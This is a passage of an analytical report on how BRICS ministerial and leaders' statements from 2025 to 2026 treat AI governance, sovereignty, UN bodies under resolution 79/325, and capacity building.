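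Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, reported for Brazil's public news agency that the group was advocating global sharing of technology and knowledge. This reading is generous, because the leaders added "in line with national policies and priorities" to the ministers' sentence on open source, and the section on copyright supports the opposite reading.

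The leaders' AI statement does not contain the phrase "human rights". The leaders did support each country's right to regulate and develop AI "while upholding fundamental rights", and the UNESCO recommendation they endorsed is built around human rights. *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, by Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa, compares the statement with one by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet. It finds that the Coalition's text centres on human rights and the BRICS text on digital sovereignty. The Coalition also named practical tools, such as risk assessments and due diligence by companies, and UN guidelines on business and human rights. The BRICS statement includes audits and human oversight, but ties them less closely to the rights of individuals.

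### Sovereignty and UN-centred governance

Access Partnership's *BRICS Takes Stance on Global AI Governance Frameworks*, a note from a technology policy consultancy, found "inherent tensions between sovereignty and global standards" in the ministers' Rio text. If global governance has to operate under national frameworks, a government that dislikes a UN rule can pass a law against it and claim to be following the BRICS position. The leaders made this slightly easier in their summit declaration. Their AI statement and the declaration share a sentence about international collaboration on AI "with the United Nations at its core", but the declaration adds "in accordance with sovereign laws".

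Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, makes a different criticism. Basu argues that China promotes AI governance at the UN because it increasingly believes it can control the organisation, and because it wants support there for a view of technology that puts the state first. On this account, UN-centred governance is compatible with sovereignty because governments protect one another's freedom to regulate, but citizens who object to how their own government uses AI get little help. Basu adds that developing countries have not accepted China's vision wholesale and that many also want human rights safeguards. The leaders' references to fundamental rights and independent audits give this point some support.

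The UN is an organisation of sovereign states, and most of its binding rules apply to a state because that state agreed to them. A UN process gives a country outside the G7 and the OECD a part in the negotiations, and therefore more control over the rules it will live with. Belli describes digital sovereignty in BRICS as a claim to "co-determination" of the international digital order, not a wish to be left alone. Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026), in *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion using the philosopher John Rawls's term "overlapping consensus". The members agree on general principles because each can interpret them to suit its own interests. They want to act together in international forums but have no plan for a regulator above the state.

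In paragraph 35 of the Rio text, the ministers urged all states to sign and ratify the new UN convention on cybercrime "in accordance with domestic laws, processes and procedures". Sovereignty and UN rules are compatible here because national law governs how a state joins the convention, and the convention binds the state once it has joined.

But this example also shows the weakness of the AI wording. The ministers did not ask for a treaty on AI, and they placed governance itself, not just the decision to join, under national frameworks. General treaty law puts the treaty first, because a state cannot use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty it has accepted. The objection is therefore wrong about sovereignty and the UN in general, but fair about paragraph 56, whose wording lets a government support UN-centred governance without expecting to change anything at home.

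An overlapping consensus can also cover very little. Jiang finds that Russia understands AI sovereignty mainly as technological independence, India stresses computing power, and South Africa includes citizens' rights to information and participation. Brazil, India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates put the UN at the centre of their AI diplomacy, while Russia prefers to work through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group in Eurasia. In December 2025 Russia's BRICS Sherpa, Sergey Ryabkov, acknowledged that BRICS did not yet have common rules on AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*.

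For most members, the more immediate limit on sovereignty is a shortage of computing power. SAIIA says the United States has about three-quarters of the high-performance computing used to train advanced AI, and describes the sovereignty of BRICS countries other than China as "rented". Paragraph 57 is therefore more important to the argument than it looks, because a government that cannot build or run AI has little to exercise its sovereignty over. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) recommends that states share computing facilities and buy equipment jointly, with help from the UN and development banks. Belli argues that such cooperation "does not diminish sovereignty" because it gives countries more suppliers to choose from, but concedes that unequal capacity and diverging interests make it hard to sustain.

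## From New York, September 2025, to New Delhi, 2026: new UN bodies and a change of wording

The foreign ministers met in New York on 26 September 2025, less than three months after the leaders' AI statement. India chaired the meeting as the next year's host. In their joint media statement, published that day (BRICS, 2025), the ministers covered AI in one paragraph, number 46. It has four sentences and about 200 words, 117 of them in the first sentence.

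This was the first AI paragraph that all the enlarged group's foreign ministers had formally agreed on. They could repeat the leaders' July compromise on the Security Council, which probably made a joint text easier to reach.

### Paragraph 46

The ministers began with the importance of making international AI governance "inclusive and representative through meaningful participation", especially from the Global South. In Rio they had described the UN system as already "fully inclusive and representative". They were more candid in the new wording, which treats inclusion as something governments still have to achieve. Meaningful participation also requires more than attendance, since a small delegation without technical experts can go to every meeting without influencing any of them. The ministers did not say what would make participation meaningful.

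The ministers' main demand was for "collective efforts at the United Nations on AI governance". The forum is the same as in Rio, but "collective efforts" is looser than "strengthening AI international governance", because efforts need not produce any rules.

The ministers wanted these efforts to uphold AI "for good and for all". The phrase is better evidence of where the wording came from than of policy. China had used it in the title of its own AI capacity-building plan in September 2024.

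The phrase "equitable access to resources critical for responsible AI development" is more substantial. In April the ministers had wanted AI governance to be "accessible", and now they wanted access to what a country needs to build AI. They did not list these resources, but they probably meant chips, computing power and data. In paragraph 49 they called the peaceful use of science and technology an "inalienable right". Both passages are consistent with China's objections to American controls on chip exports, though neither mentions chips. India was about to make the sharing of AI resources a theme of an international summit, so it had its own reason to like the phrase.

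The ministers also supported AI that reflects "economic, linguistic, and cultural diversities". This is a practical concern in countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa, where many people speak languages that are scarce in the data used to train AI.

In this paragraph, the ministers' closest reference to danger is the phrase "trustworthy AI systems". They dropped their Rio demand that governance "must mitigate potential risks", along with the words "safe" and "secure". They called for action against "disinformation and deepfakes" (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people) separately, in paragraph 48, on ICTs.

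### What the ministers kept and dropped from Rio

The ministers repeated the two main elements of the Rio paragraph on capacity building, looking forward to BRICS cooperation to help developing countries with AI and citing resolution 78/311. They added no detail about this cooperation.

The ministers dropped the sentence on open-source development and the term "data sovereignty". They may only have been saving space, as they were merging two paragraphs into one. The omission is not a change of policy, because in paragraph 3 they committed to implementing the leaders' AI statement, which contains the same point about open source.

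The loss of the UN Charter clause is harder to interpret. In Rio, governance had to "operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter", but in New York it only had to take into account "national policies, regulations and applicable international agreements". These agreements could include much more than the Charter, though "applicable" presumably limits them to those a state has joined.

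The change from "operate under" to "taking into account" also weakens the condition, for national law as well as for the Charter. National regulatory frameworks appear again at the end of the sentence, but there they seem to limit how countries use AI, not how the world governs it. On this reading, the ministers softened the part of the Rio text that most easily let a government put its own legislation above a UN rule. This reading is uncertain because the sentence is loosely constructed. The ministers also strengthened another protection for governments by requiring AI governance to "ensure" sovereignty rather than "respect" it.

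### Resolution 79/325 and its two bodies

In the last sentence of paragraph 46, the ministers welcomed General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the two bodies that governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact. "Welcomed" is more favourable than the BRICS leaders' wording on the Compact itself, and Russia and Iran accepted it even though they had earlier contested the package containing the Compact.

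The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The UN Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. Their main job is to write a yearly report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Assembly wanted this report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The experts can describe how likely a harm is, but they are not supposed to tell governments which laws to pass. They cannot inspect AI systems or compel companies to hand over data.

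The Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss AI governance. The Assembly scheduled the first one for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, each alongside an existing UN event. The Dialogue cannot make rules. The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI, which fits the ministers' reference to AI governance "for peaceful purposes" but leaves out weapons, the use of AI that most directly concerns international security.

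Smaller BRICS members mainly gain information and access. A government with few AI specialists gets an assessment that no single company or rival state has written, and it can question larger powers at a meeting open to everyone. Neither body provides computing power or trained staff, so they do not replace capacity building.

### The American objections

Two days before the BRICS ministers met, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, spoke about AI at the UN Security Council. He rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" and argued that a good future with AI depended on national independence and sovereignty, not on bureaucratic management.

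The BRICS ministers had also invoked sovereignty, but they wanted governments to protect it inside a UN process, while Kratsios wanted to protect it by keeping international bodies out. They differed partly because the United States has the leading AI companies and much of the world's computing power, so it can influence how others use AI without a UN forum, which most BRICS members cannot do.

The two new bodies are advisory and cannot order a government or company to do anything, so "centralized control" is the wrong description of them. A more careful version of the objection is that advisory bodies can gain influence. Officials may turn a panel's findings into technical standards or trade conditions, which a government that stayed silent early on may find hard to resist later. But this is also a reason to take part, since a government outside the discussion has less chance of changing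 the findings.

The ministers responded collectively by welcoming resolution 79/325, and did not mention the United States in their AI paragraph. They made a related complaint in paragraph 5, where they deplored attempts to undermine multilateral institutions, including by "deliberately withholding assessed contributions", the compulsory dues that pay for the UN's regular work. They named no country, but the United States is the largest contributor and was behind on its payments.

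In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

### New Delhi, May 2026

India hosted the ministers' standalone meeting on 14 and 15 May 2026. For the second year running, the meeting ended without a joint statement, and India issued a chair's statement instead. Al Jazeera attributed this to divisions over the Iran war, in a report quoted with the text of the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026). India's World's *The Delhi Meeting* counts 63 paragraphs in the statement, including two with footnoted reservations and one that acknowledges differing views on West Asia (the Middle East).

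The reservations concern Gaza and the Red Sea, so no member recorded an objection to the wording on AI. According to Lokmat Times' *"BRICS Ministers found common ground despite differences," says MEA*, Sudhakar Dalela, a senior official in India's foreign ministry, said members had found common ground on almost all matters. Dalela had an interest in presenting the meeting as a success, but the small number of reservations supports his claim.

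AI appears in paragraphs 49 and 50. In paragraph 49 the ministers described it as an "immense opportunity" for growth and sustainable development. They listed areas where international cooperation would be essential, including energy efficiency, science and "mitigating potential risks". With the last phrase, they returned to the concern with risk that they had dropped in New York.

The paragraph does not mention the UN, the new scientific panel, the Dialogue, resolution 78/311 or capacity building. Like the Cape Town paragraph, it has no protections for sovereignty or national law.

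The ministers still supported the UN in general. In paragraph 52, on ICT security, they underscored "the central role of the UN". In paragraph 12 they took note of the Global Digital Compact, and at the end of paragraph 49 they committed themselves to implementing the leaders' 2025 AI statement, which puts the UN at the core of AI governance. They had made the same commitment in New York. UN-centred AI governance therefore remained BRICS policy, though paragraph 49 includes it only by reference to the leaders' statement.

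India's role as drafter may partly explain the change in wording. India was the only BRICS member that had not sponsored resolution 78/311, and a host has more control over a chair's statement than over a joint one. However, the New York text, which India also oversaw as chair, cites the resolution, so India was evidently willing to accept the citation when the other members wanted it. The ministers may also have seen less need to call for UN bodies that now existed, though this would not explain why they dropped capacity building.

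In paragraph 50, the ministers recognised that AI was creating jobs but also "posing challenges such as job displacement and inequality". They encouraged cooperation on labour policy but did not propose a particular measure such as retraining or income support. BRICS had listed employment among its AI worries in 2022, but the foreign ministers had left it out of their AI paragraphs since then.

### India's summit and the wording of paragraph 49

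In paragraph 49 the ministers congratulated India on the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting it had held in New Delhi that February. The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) groups its subjects under seven "Chakras", or pillars. Bhavsar (2026) summarised them for an Indian newspaper in *AI Impact Summit 2026*. The table compares the pillars with the ministers' wording.

| Theme of India's summit | Wording in paragraph 49 |
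|---|---|
| Human capital | None |
| Access for social empowerment | "inclusiveness" |
| Secure and trusted systems | "safety, security", "reliability", "trustworthy AI technologies" |
| Energy efficiency | "promoting energy efficiency of AI systems" |
| Science | "fostering AI Science and Innovation" |
| Democratising AI resources | "enhancing accessibility of AI resources" |
| Economic growth and social good | "leveraging AI for economic growth and social good" |

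The drafters very likely worked from the summit's themes, because the references to energy efficiency, science and access to AI resources are fairly specific and appear together. Words such as "safety" and "inclusiveness" are weak evidence, since they appear in almost every diplomatic text on AI. Human capital, the closest of the seven themes to capacity building, is the only one without a counterpart. Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers recognised India's focus on "capacity building initiatives and skill development", but in a paragraph about innovation that does not mention AI by name.

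Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. Kratsios represented the United States at the summit and again rejected global governance of AI there. The BRICS ministers therefore borrowed most of their list in paragraph 49 from a text that the United States could accept. Eight months earlier, they had welcomed UN bodies whose membership the United States later voted against.

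The ministers also acknowledged China's World AI Conference in Shanghai and its contribution to cooperation "for good and for all", the phrase they had used in New York. They did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed at the 2025 conference. The ministers praised the two largest members' conferences but gave neither country support for a new institution.

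### The leaders' declaration of September 2026

The leaders reached an agreement after their ministers had failed to. On 12 September 2026 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that the leaders had unanimously adopted the New Delhi Declaration, according to IANS's *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve* (2026).

The leaders' wording on AI follows the ministers' May text. People's Daily's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports that they recognised that AI presents "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". This is the ministers' opening sentence with "opportunity" made plural. A longer Chinese summary, People's Daily's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), adds that the leaders considered the use of AI for growth and social good essential to a fair future for all countries, especially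 those of the Global South. They also praised the Shanghai conference.

The summary mentions neither India's AI summit nor the UN's role in AI. But *People's Daily* is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and an abridgement for its readers would naturally keep the Chinese conference and could easily omit the Indian one. The overlap with the May text is firmer evidence than these omissions. Although ministers had written that text without full agreement on the Middle East, the leaders reused its language on AI, as they had reused the Rio chair's statement the year before.

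China was due to host the foreign ministers in New York later that September, as the incoming chair for 2027.

### Capacity building in practice

After the leaders adopted the declaration, Modi told them that they now had to "convert these resolutions into concrete results". By then, BRICS had made the same general offer on AI capacity building several times. The results it has reported are mostly centres, working groups and meetings.

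The China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, which Xi had described to the Kazan summit, is the body most clearly devoted to AI. It was operating under that name by May 2025, when its logo was photographed in Shanghai. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN used the photograph to illustrate *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025). The Center began as a Chinese proposal that other members had only noted, so its work is better evidence of what China is willing to offer than of a shared BRICS programme.

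The BRICS Center for Industrial Competences, which works with the UN's industrial development agency, has more collective backing. The ministers encouraged members to join it in both September 2025 and May 2026. In September 2026 the leaders welcomed the start of its operations, including exchanges on the use of AI in industry, according to People's Daily. They also credited a working group on smart manufacturing and robotics with sharing technical solutions and training skilled workers. This work comes closer than anything else in the 2026 texts to delivering the help the ministers had offered, but it concerns factories in BRICS countries, while the offer was to developing countries in general.

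Other projects moved more slowly. Three years after Xi announced the AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, the leaders were still encouraging all members to nominate national branches of the institute. In May 2026, the ministers welcomed progress on a study of submarine cables between BRICS countries. The cables could eventually give members faster access to computing facilities abroad, but the ministers were still examining whether the network was technically and economically feasible.

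None of these passages gives a sum of money or the number of people trained in AI. In the English text published as El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders welcomed more than 400 meetings and other engagements, held in thirty Indian cities during the year on every subject that BRICS covers. Members may well have trained people through national programmes that the declarations do not record, but with no figures, nobody can tell how much of this help would have happened without BRICS.

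The most obvious source of money for AI is the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded to finance infrastructure and development. Computing centres, power supplies and data networks would all fit that purpose. In September 2025 and again in May 2026, the ministers devoted a long paragraph to the bank and praised its support for innovation and infrastructure, but they did not ask it to finance AI either time.
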